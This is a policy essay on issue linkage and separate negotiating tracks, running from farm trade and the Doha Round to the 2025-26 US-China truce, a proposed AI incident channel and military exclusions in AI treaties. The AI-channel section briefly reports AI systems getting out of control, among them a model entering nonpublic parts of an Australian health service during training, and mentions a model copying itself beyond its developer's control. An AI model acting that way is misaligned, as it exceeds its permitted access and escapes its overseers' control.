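Davis sorted outcomes into no, minor and major liberalization, then estimated how the chance of each changed with the strength of the link, controlling for factors such as American threats and economic growth. Going from no link to the strongest raised the predicted chance of major liberalization by 70 percentage points in talks with Japan and 41 points in talks with the European Union. The margins of error are wide, from 45 to 86 points for Japan and from 16 to 62 for Europe, but even the lower figures are substantial. American threats added about 38 points in Japan and had no clear effect in Europe.

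Her explanation fits Putnam's two-level game. Exporters of cars or machinery have a reason to argue with farmers when they can get their own deal only if the farm talks succeed. In December 1991, GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, released a draft that tied all parts of the Uruguay Round together. Japanese exporters endorsed it at once and urged their government to be more flexible on farming. Two years later, Japan agreed to let in some foreign rice. But at the 1998 APEC talks, where countries could choose which sectors to open, Japanese business stayed mostly silent while the government refused any concession on fish.

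This worked only if exporters believed that farming was linked to the other subjects. Davis credits several events with making the link believable in the Uruguay Round. The United States was willing to negotiate over its own protected farm products, which it had not been in the Tokyo Round. Latin American delegations walked out of a 1990 meeting in Brussels, saying they would negotiate nothing without a serious farm deal. Dunkel's draft then made it harder to settle the other subjects without farming.

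Davis also found that legal rulings, which usually concerned farm products alone, worked almost as well as packages in Japan. When a GATT panel ruled that a Japanese farm policy broke trade law, the predicted chance of major liberalization rose by 66 percentage points. Japanese politicians could tell farmers that they were obeying international rules rather than giving in to Washington. Similar rulings had no significant effect on the European Union, which kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite losing twice. A ruling can therefore open a protected market without a package, but only if the losing side respects it.

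### What the farm-trade data cannot settle

About 47 of Davis's cases come from the Uruguay Round, and they probably make up most of those with the highest score. Her estimate therefore comes close to comparing one round with everything else. Other things changed in those years, including the European Union's own farm policy, and the statistics cannot fully separate their effects from the package's. Products settled in the same bargain are not independent evidence either, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than her margins of error.

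Davis's outcome measure is also generous, because it counts replacing a quota with a tariff as major liberalization even though a government can set the tariff high enough to stop all imports. In *Agricultural Trade*, a review of her 2003 book, Schoppa noted that Japan eventually set its rice tariff at about 450%.

Schoppa objected mainly that governments choose how to structure a negotiation, so a strong link may result from power and not be a separate cause of success. In the Tokyo Round, the Europeans worked hard to keep industrial tariffs, which they wanted to cut, apart from farm trade, which they did not want to open. In the Uruguay Round, the United States had enough support from other food exporters to insist on tying the two together. Davis replied that a structure lasts once governments have set it up, and that they would not argue over it so much if it made no difference. The reply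 is reasonable, but it does not show how a weaker government could impose a package that a stronger one opposes.

Both of the large rounds in the data ended in agreement, which is perhaps more important for anyone planning a package. So Davis could estimate how much a strong link helped when a round succeeded, but not how often a round built on such links would fail altogether.

### Cancún and the Singapore issues

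WTO members started another round in Doha in 2001, again as a single undertaking. The agenda included the four Singapore issues, named after the city where ministers first took them up in 1996. These were foreign investment, competition policy, openness in government purchasing, and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures).

Trade facilitation was the least controversial of these subjects, and investment and competition were the most. The European Union and Japan wanted to keep all four together because investment and competition would probably have had no chance alone, according to *Special Report on WTO Cancun Ministerial Preparations, Number 4*, by the Japanese trade association JMCTI. This was closer to tactical linkage than to the exchange in the Uruguay Round, because its sponsors used an easy subject to advance difficult ones and offered opponents of an investment agreement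 little in return within the four subjects.

Many developing countries thought the new rules would prevent them from favoring local companies, such as through lower taxes, according to Africa Renewal's *New WTO proposals stir controversy*. They could also block the talks easily because members had agreed, as the WTO records, to begin negotiations on these subjects only by "explicit consensus" on how to conduct them.

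Ministers met in Cancún in September 2003 to decide whether to open talks on the four topics. On the last day the European trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, offered to drop investment and competition, although France and Germany were unhappy. JMCTI described several responses, including Malaysia's refusal to discuss government purchasing. African governments would not accept talks on any of the topics, and South Korea still wanted all four. The chairman, Luis Ernesto Derbez of Mexico, then closed the conference. Khor wrote in *An Analysis of the WTO's Fifth Ministerial Conference* that this surprised delegates, who had expected to continue into the night.

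The Singapore issues were the immediate cause of the collapse, but Cancún might have failed without them. Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *The Fifth WTO Ministerial Conference* says they triggered the failure and mentions progress on farming. But UN News' *WTO disappointed by Cancún setback* also lists farm subsidies among the causes, and the trade newsletter WTTL (2003) called agriculture the central issue. Delegates might have reached the farm dispute a few hours later and failed to resolve it. Lamy's offer also came very late. Governments that had spent two years organizing against the four subjects had little time to consider a smaller set, and some may have hoped to get rid of the rest by waiting.

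On August 1, 2004, World Trade Organization members agreed to negotiate on trade facilitation and drop the other three Singapore issues. In Third World Network's *The Twists and Turns of the Singapore Issues* (2004), campaigners warned that European officials might use "drop" to mean something quite different from its apparent meaning. The decision ruled out work toward negotiations on the three subjects only for the rest of the Doha Round. A group of members later began talks on a much narrower subject, simplifying procedures for foreign investors.

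Members never completed the Doha package, even after dropping the three subjects. Ministers again failed to reach a deal in 2008, mainly because the United States and India disagreed over how far poor countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from import surges.

Negotiators completed the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which covers customs procedures, in Bali in December 2013. It lets a developing country decide for each measure whether to apply it immediately, after a delay, or only after receiving help. A government worried about the cost of modernizing its ports therefore had little reason to block everyone else. But customs was still not completely separate from other topics, and a member with a veto can link topics again long after negotiators think they have separated them. Ministers had approved the customs agreement along with decisions on farming and development, and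 in July 2014 India refused to let it go forward until India got firmer protection for its public food stocks. India gave way that November, after the United States agreed to better terms.

### An agreement on one sector

Negotiators can also make a deal without a package. At the same 1996 meeting in Singapore, 29 governments signed on to the Information Technology Agreement, which abolished tariffs on computers, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and related goods. *Single Undertaking A Strait Jacket Or Variable Geometry*, a study of WTO negotiating rules, lists the agreement among single-issue negotiations held outside the single undertaking.

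The agreement worked without concessions from other sectors partly because electronics is a large and varied business. A country could import foreign computers and export components, so many governments expected to gain from that sector alone. The participants gave the tariff cuts to all WTO members, including those that had promised nothing. To limit this free riding, they made the agreement conditional on enough countries joining to cover about 90% of world trade in the products, a level they reached in 1997. In 2015 a group of members added about 200 more products, after the United States and China settled their differences over the list.

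India joined the first agreement but stayed out of the expansion because its officials believed that cheap imports had badly damaged Indian electronics makers. A broader package might have compensated India, for example by making it easier for its software engineers to work abroad. An agreement on one sector is quicker to negotiate, but it leaves fewer ways to compensate the losers. The agreement also covered tariffs without limiting the export controls on chips that now divide Washington and Beijing.

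### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

A legislature can link two issues that its country's negotiators want to keep separate. In 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the ordinary American tariffs instead of much higher ones. That summer the Soviet government put a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, most of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment denying ordinary tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive the amendment only under certain conditions.

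The threat of the law led Moscow to stop enforcing the tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating the bill. Kissinger then arranged a compromise in which Jackson would allow a waiver in return for informal Soviet assurances. In October 1974 Jackson announced that he expected about 60,000 people a year to leave, but Soviet officials denied promising this. Congress also put a low ceiling on loans to the Soviet Union, which made the reward smaller. In January 1975, days after President Gerald Ford signed the law, Moscow rejected the trade agreement.

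| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union, approximately | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Before the trade agreement |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress debates the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,000 | The amendment takes effect |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II |
| 1984 | 1,000 | US–Soviet relations are very poor |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Gorbachev relaxes controls |

Emigration fell between 1973 and 1975, which critics of the amendment cite as evidence against it. But the drop had already begun in 1974, and a war in the Middle East had made Israel less attractive to some emigrants. The later figures don't clearly show whether the amendment helped or hurt, because it was in force throughout the rise to 1979, the collapse that followed and the recovery. Emigration followed the general state of relations more closely than it followed the law. The amendment was more effective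 elsewhere. Romania, for example, wanted American trade enough to accept yearly reviews of its emigration policy.

Congress had made the link believable, as Davis would recommend, but had left Soviet leaders no tolerable way to comply. They would have had to change a domestic policy in public, under foreign supervision, for a modest commercial gain. The link was also hard to remove. Congress did not lift it for Russia until 2012, about two decades after Russians had become free to leave.

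### The truce on rare earths and export controls

In autumn 2025, the United States and China added to their export controls within two weeks of each other, then traded the additions away. A company on the Commerce Department's list of restricted buyers could sometimes get around the license rules by buying through a subsidiary. On September 29, the department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, affecting thousands of businesses, many of them Chinese.

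China responded with controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. China processes most of the world's supply. It had begun to control some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls on October 9, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes. The new rules covered some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material and required special review of rare earth sales for advanced chipmaking. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

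Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans. The United States suspended its new ownership rule and lowered some tariffs. Both governments had justified their controls on national security grounds, but each accepted commercial concessions in the same deal.

The United States and China could exchange suspensions of export controls because neither gave up its main ones. The United States kept its list of restricted companies and its limits on advanced chips, and China kept its April controls on rare earths. Each side suspended a recent addition rather than repealing it, so officials could still call it necessary and could restore it quickly if the other side broke the deal. Both measures were also export controls, and it is easier to exchange one export control for another than to decide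 how many soybeans one is worth.

The arrangement could give governments a reason to invent restrictions so that they can suspend them in exchange for concessions. And if officials call a rule essential to security and suspend it six weeks later, foreign governments may take the next such claim less seriously. American officials could answer that China's control of rare earths left them little choice. That is probably true, but it also suggests that Beijing will use the same pressure again.

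The truce was due to end in November 2026. Bessent announced a two-month extension on September 23, while the governments considered "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans, but Washington renewed the truce even though he also said China was falling short on other farm products. Greer said the extension came with lower tariffs on some goods while talks on a broader agreement continued, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*.

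Both governments put the extension into legal form shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported. The measures now expire on these dates:

| Suspended measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|
| American restrictions on companies at least half owned by listed ones | January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | January 10, 2027 |
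| China's separate restrictions on selling critical minerals to the United States | January 27, 2027 |

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) gives the American date, and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists the goods under the October controls. The separate restrictions include the December 2024 ban on gallium and germanium.

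China's suspension of export restrictions on those minerals was due to expire on November 27, 2026. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) dates the news of its renewal to November 24, eight days after the Commerce Department's rule on rented computing power, to which Beijing had threatened to respond. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension end. Instead, it renewed the suspension for only two months, so it can use the same threat again in January.

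No part of the truce deals with the most advanced chips. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start there to build trust. A year into the truce, the two sides have not yet moved from soybeans to chips.

### Why some packages held

The Uruguay Round covered so many subjects that a government could lose on one and still gain on another, which is how linking issues creates a deal in theory. Most of the gains were also divisible, so negotiators who disagreed about a tariff could settle on a smaller cut or a longer delay. Soviet leaders and Jackson could also have compromised on a number of emigrants, but less easily on whether Congress had any right to set one. The WTO also gave members a court and a way to retaliate in one subject for a violation in another, so a government could not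 easily accept the parts of the agreement it liked and ignore the rest.

The Doha Round had all of these features and still failed, so they are not sufficient. The main difference was probably that a country that stayed out in 1994 could lose its existing rights under GATT, while a government that blocked the Doha package kept all its WTO rights. Many exporters in rich countries had also obtained much of what they wanted in earlier rounds. An institution that can enforce a signed package still cannot make governments sign if they are comfortable without it.

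The United States and China have no comparable institution for AI. If they traded chip access for cooperation on safety, they would have to enforce the bargain as they do their trade truce, with short deadlines and the threat of restoring whatever they had suspended. This works fairly well for tariffs and licenses, which a government can reimpose in a day. It would work less well for chips, because the United States could not take back those it had already shipped, even if it stopped further shipments.

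## Can a separate track survive a breakdown elsewhere?

Short deadlines hold the US–China trade truce together, but they also mean it could collapse quickly and end the AI dialogue too. One remedy would be to give AI its own track, so officials could keep working on accidents while their colleagues argued over chips or tariffs. Washington has tried this with Beijing on climate change, military safety and nuclear weapons, and each time China suspended the talks because of disputes over Taiwan. Yet Soviet and American naval officers kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and Russians and Americans continued to share a space station after Russia invaded Ukraine.

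### Kerry's oasis

When John Kerry became President Biden's climate envoy in January 2021, he described climate as a standalone issue and promised not to trade away American positions on other issues for progress on it. He was partly reassuring Americans who feared he would go easy on China over human rights. Chinese officials took the promise to mean that cooperating on climate would gain them nothing on other issues. The Asia Society noted that Zhao Lijian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, dismissed the standalone approach early on.

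Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told American lawmakers in July 2021 that the negotiators had kept other disputes out of the talks, such as reports of forced labor in Chinese solar panel factories, according to CNN (2021). He said climate and human rights were things "we can separate out". Solar panels were an awkward example, because both countries needed them to cut their emissions.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered in a video call with Kerry on September 1. He said Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too, according to the Chinese transcript reported in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 2 September 2021* (2021). The warning had no immediate effect, and two months later the two governments agreed at the UN climate conference in Glasgow to cooperate on clean power, methane and forests.

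In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded by canceling three sets of military talks, according to *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation: returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, fighting transnational crime, drug control and climate talks, according to a translation from the China Aerospace Studies Institute (2022), a US Air Force research center.

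An American official complained that halting climate cooperation would only "punish the world". A Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that there had been warning of the decision, according to Newsgd's *US urged to 'stop making excuses' on climate*. Wang's remarks to Kerry made this hard to dispute. In Hou's *China suspends climate talks with US* (2022), a senior climate expert defended the decision more broadly, arguing that any cooperation requires political trust and that Pelosi had damaged that trust.

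Climate talks were also convenient to suspend. The harm from a few months without them is slow and hard to measure, and both countries could keep building wind and solar plants. The Biden administration had made climate one of its main hopes for cooperation with China, so Beijing could be sure Washington would notice the suspension.

The tracks that China stopped in August 2022 came back at very different times:

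| Track | Resumed |
|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 |
| Defense policy talks | January 2024 |
| Drug control | January 2024 |
| Talks on military safety at sea | April 2024 |
| Calls between theater commanders | September 2024 |

Biden and Xi restarted the climate talks when they met in Bali, just three months after the suspension. Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had known each other for years, and they could meet at the annual UN climate conferences. The military talks had no equivalent annual meeting, and China wanted the United States to lift its sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became defense minister in March 2023. Xi removed Li that October, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts the next month.

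A separate track may therefore recover faster, even if the original quarrel disrupts it too. But this is only one case, and climate was probably the easiest concession for Xi to make in Bali. The climate track later suffered when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and began to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

### The call in February 2023

China did not list its crisis telephone line to the Pentagon among its countermeasures of August 2022, so the line still existed when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on February 4, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalled that the Chinese military did not connect the call and warned that an AI hotline could fail in the same way.

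China's Defense Ministry said the United States had used force and so had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials think a crisis line is most useful when the atmosphere is bad. Chinese officials have tended to treat a call as a sign of political goodwill, and some suspect that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. The minister may also not have been authorized to say anything, because the party leadership would have had to settle China's position first.

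Washington itself withheld contact as a sanction in the same week. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing the day before the balloon came down, although he could have used the visit to discuss it. His decision was easy to defend at home, where few politicians wanted him in Beijing while the balloon was still overhead.

### A halt to talks, but a warning anyway

In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation, citing American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, and American officials had complained that China gave no substantive reply to their proposals. The State Department compared the decision to Russia's refusal to discuss nuclear arms during the war in Ukraine.

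By stopping the talks, China denied American officials a chance to learn more about its growing nuclear force, which they wanted, and lost little itself. Secrecy helps the country with fewer weapons, because a rival cannot be sure of destroying what it cannot find. China was also more selective than in 2022, since it kept the newly restored military contacts. This suggests that Chinese leaders by then saw more value in those contacts, or at least did not want to rebuild them a second time.

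Some nuclear cooperation continued while the arms-control talks were suspended. That September, China told the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China had a practical reason to give notice, because a country that sees an unexpected launch may mistake it for an attack.

### The rules for ships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. Captains cut across each other's bows, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews aimed guns at ships they did not intend to sink. In 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it at the Moscow summit in May 1972, about two weeks after Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbors.

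The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and announce dangerous exercises several days ahead. It barred them from simulating attacks by pointing weapons, but did not limit the number of ships or where they could go. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between vessels, which the Americans rejected, and the two sides left out submerged submarines. Complaints went through naval attachés rather than ambassadors, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them.

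The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A dispute over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 meeting, but the navies held it later that year. Serious incidents became less common, though the agreement could not stop a government that wanted to cause one. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where Moscow disputed their right to sail.

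The United States and China have had a similar arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, since 1998. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren treat it as a model for AI. They argue that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. But talks under the agreement were among those China canceled over Pelosi's visit, which makes it an odd model in one respect. The two militaries held no talks under it between December 2021 and April 2024, including the months when a collision near Taiwan would have been most dangerous.

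Both agreements are narrow, concern safety at sea and involve military officers, so these features cannot explain why one lasted better. One difference is that the 1972 agreement gave captains rules to follow every day, whether or not the two sides were meeting, while the 1998 agreement was mainly a promise to meet. Another is geography. By 1972 the Soviet navy was sailing in the Mediterranean and the Atlantic, and its captains had as much to fear from a collision as the Americans did. American and Chinese ships mostly encounter each other near China, where Chinese officials object to the American presence itself. Rules that make American patrols safer also make them easier to continue, so Beijing may regard some danger as useful.

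### The space station and the Wolf Amendment

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. It had little choice, because the United States had retired the space shuttle in 2011 and was buying seats on Russian capsules for its astronauts. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline instead, but Russia kept selling the seats, eventually for more than $80 million each.

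By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American companies could carry astronauts too. The station still depended on both countries, because Russian engines raised its orbit and American solar panels supplied power to the Russian section. Rogozin, by then the head of Russia's space agency, warned that the station might fall to Earth without Russian help. That summer, his successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Russia carried out neither threat. In July 2022 the two countries' space agencies agreed to fly each other's crew members without payment, and Russia later committed to the station until 2028.

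Russian space officials were willing to end projects that they could do without. Within weeks of the invasion, Russia refused to launch satellites for OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government, and stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. The European Space Agency withdrew from a joint mission to Mars. Like the station, these projects were run by engineers and had no direct military purpose. Mutual dependence is therefore the most likely reason that the station survived when they did not, since Russian cosmonauts had nowhere else to go.

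Depending on another country can also be expensive, as the cost of the seats shows, and Congress decided not to risk depending on China. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, worried about espionage and human rights, added a clause to NASA's budget law that bars the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific approval. Congress has kept renewing the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment. China never joined the International Space Station and has since built its own station.

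Supporters of the amendment can argue that China cannot use a joint project as leverage if there isn't one, while critics can argue that China built a space station anyway and that the United States gave up any influence over it. We can't tell who is right, because nobody knows what a joint program would have taught China or how it would have fared after 2022. Even under the amendment, NASA was able to cooperate with China's space agency on safety. In 2021, when both countries had spacecraft orbiting Mars, the two agencies exchanged orbital data to reduce the risk of a collision.

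### Did the 2015 cyber pledge work?

In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge was narrow and did not cover ordinary spying, but it was still made under outside pressure, since the Obama administration had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies before Xi's visit. The two governments also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases.

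Reports conflict on how well the pledge worked. Three weeks after it was made, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had been trying to break into American technology and drug companies since the day after the announcement. In June 2016 another company, FireEye, reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to fewer than ten. By late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency had said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

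CrowdStrike and FireEye could both be right, because theft can decline without stopping. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. American prosecutors had recently charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Xi was also bringing the military's scattered cyber units under tighter control. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the decline may mean that hackers became more careful. The pledge, backed by the threat of sanctions, probably helped keep break-ins down for a year or two.

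Kimmel is harsher, calling the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the government's intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. An American company could show that somebody in China had copied its designs, but not that an official had ordered the theft to help a Chinese competitor. By contrast, a Soviet captain who aimed his guns at an American destroyer in 1975 broke the rules in full view of its crew.

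### How the AI incident channel compares

As of mid-November 2026, the planned AI incident channel had no publicly known staff or threshold for warnings, so it is too early to say whether it would survive a crisis over Taiwan. The older cases suggest what to look for.

Regular use would help a separate track survive, because officials who exchange messages every day notice when the messages stop. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal for warnings about AI incidents that threaten national security. A channel reserved for such incidents could go unused for months, though a much lower threshold would keep it busy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems getting out of control by August, 306 of them in July, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) on the Chinese business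 site Huxiu.

Most such cases would not interest a foreign government. EconoTimes mentions one from June, in which an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian health statistics service during training. American officials would have had some reason to tell Australia about it, but less reason to tell China. A better way to keep the channel in use might be to add routine work, such as the regular information exchanges and post-incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose. Washington and Moscow send test messages over their own hotline every hour, which confirms that someone is at the other end.

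Whether a separate track survives also depends on who staffs it. Bessent leads on the American side, and Huxiu wrote in September that no Chinese agency had clearly taken charge of the hotline. If finance and trade officials run it, they would also have to carry out any retaliation in a tariff dispute. Godek and Elmgren propose bringing in technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and handling military AI accidents through the existing defense channels. That would bring the channel closer to the naval model. But naval officers could see a near collision for themselves, while engineers at a private company will often be the first to understand an AI accident. Each government would need a way to hear from them within hours.

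The Chinese officials on duty would also need advance permission to answer in a crisis. Otherwise an AI warning could wait for a political decision, as Austin's call did.

A separate track could survive a breakdown elsewhere only if both countries would lose something when it stopped. Lawfare describes a case in which they clearly would. A highly advanced AI system in a third country starts gathering money on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure, and the two governments have minutes to respond. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial talks to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. AI-enabled biological, chemical and nuclear threats and the risks from nonstate actors, where the two governments' interests mostly coincide, were among the topics that scored best on feasibility and value combined. However, the sample was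 only thirteen people, all Kimmel's own contacts, and the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks.

In other incidents, one side has more to lose by warning the other than by staying silent. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding team had assembled before a senior analyst found the mistake. If the boarding had gone ahead, a quick explanation might have kept the incident from escalating. Once the Americans had called it off, they had little reason to tell Beijing that they had nearly boarded the ship.

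Even the worst accidents are only an occasional danger, so a government could suspend the channel for six months and, with luck, notice no harm, as China could with climate talks. The space station's engines are needed too often for anyone to suspend them for that long.

How much leverage a government gains by threatening to suspend the channel depends on which side wants it more. The Americans wanted it more in 2024, but interest is more balanced now that Xi has asked for closer communication on AI safety. If Chinese leaders really want the warnings, they would also lose something by suspending them. But both governments announced the channel as a result of a summit, and a government that wants to show displeasure looks for something well known that it can stop with little harm to itself. The naval agreement never attracted much attention, which probably helped.

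The channel has also existed only while the two presidents were on good terms. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that the emphasis on working-level and crisis channels suggested an effort to make the stability more durable than the leaders' relationship. The channels will need that durability because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

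Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China objects to letting either side set the threshold alone. If each government judges for itself, it can stay silent about an accident and later say that it did not seem serious. The cyber pledge had a similar weakness, which the Incidents at Sea Agreement largely avoided by naming acts that anyone could observe. An AI agreement could do the same for some events, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, though even these would be harder to see from abroad than a ship aiming its guns.

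Washington and Beijing could also make the duty to warn independent of the dialogue, so that suspending the dialogue would not suspend the duty. China set a precedent when it gave notice of its 2024 missile test while the arms-control talks were suspended. A government could still refuse to answer the phone in protest, but it would have some trouble refusing a written warning.

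## Why do AI forums take up social questions but leave out military uses?

Washington and Beijing can decide between themselves what their AI talks cover. In larger forums, dozens of governments have to agree on the scope before they can discuss anything. Most of these forums take up societal impacts and leave military uses to other bodies.

### The exclusion clauses

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and campaigners meet for up to two days. The founding resolution, 79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025), restricts both to "the non-military domain", so the panel could write a brief on AI and unemployment but not on AI and drone warfare. The Dialogue's agenda is otherwise broad, covering safe systems, human rights, open-source models,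 help for poorer countries, and AI's social, ethical and linguistic effects.

Negotiators tightened the limit to non-military uses over successive drafts. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third draft applied them to the resolution itself, and the fourth, in July 2025, extended them to everything the panel and the Dialogue would do. Some governments apparently worried that a civilian AI panel would later take up weapons, though the drafts do not show which governments. The limit is in the preamble, which carries less legal weight than the numbered paragraphs, but a panel that ignored it would probably lose the support of the governments that had asked for the limit.

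The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell AI in the EU, but Article 2 exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Negotiators added this exclusion in the last stage of the talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law. The word "exclusively" narrows this exclusion somewhat. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a chain of shops, the Act still applies to the shops' use of it.

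The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), places "matters relating to national defence" outside the treaty. Governments also need not apply the convention to AI that protects their national security interests, but they must still respect international law, including human rights, when they use such AI. The convention had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU became the first to ratify it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026).

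### Why governments wrote them

The two European bodies had legal reasons. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. *Recital 24*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, cites that treaty and adds that international law governs defense. For the Council of Europe, the European Commission (2025) points to the organization's 1949 Statute, which excludes national defense in nearly the same words as the AI convention. The Council's founders included neutral Ireland and Sweden, and NATO had been formed a month earlier, so they left defense to others. The convention's drafters, working 75 years later, therefore did not have to consider how AI might change warfare.

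The Council of Europe's Statute excludes only defense from its work, so it doesn't explain why the AI convention also exempts national security. The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council, has ruled several times on surveillance by intelligence agencies. Governments could have applied the convention to those agencies too, but chose not to.

It explains the UN clause even less. The General Assembly may discuss any question of peace and security, and it had passed a resolution on military AI eight months earlier. The need for consensus is a more likely reason. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and Rahimi-Midani (2025) wrote in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* that all 193 members agreed after months of difficult negotiations. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote. A mandate to study military AI would have given every government with a large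 army a reason to object. Russia had voted against the earlier resolution on military AI and wanted to keep talks on autonomous weapons in a Geneva forum where it has a veto. The Dialogue is also open to companies and campaigners, and no defense ministry would discuss its targeting software in front of them.

The United States opposed the panel even though it leaves out military uses, because the Trump administration objects to any UN role in governing AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against and called the panel an overreach.

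### Where the military questions went

The main forum for AI weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, diplomats there have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They decide by consensus, so any government can block a decision.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow these discussions. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may overstate support, since its count includes states that are only open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*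 (2026).

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that American and Russian objections gradually weakened the proposal. Over Friday night, the proposed "protocol" became "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference was gone.

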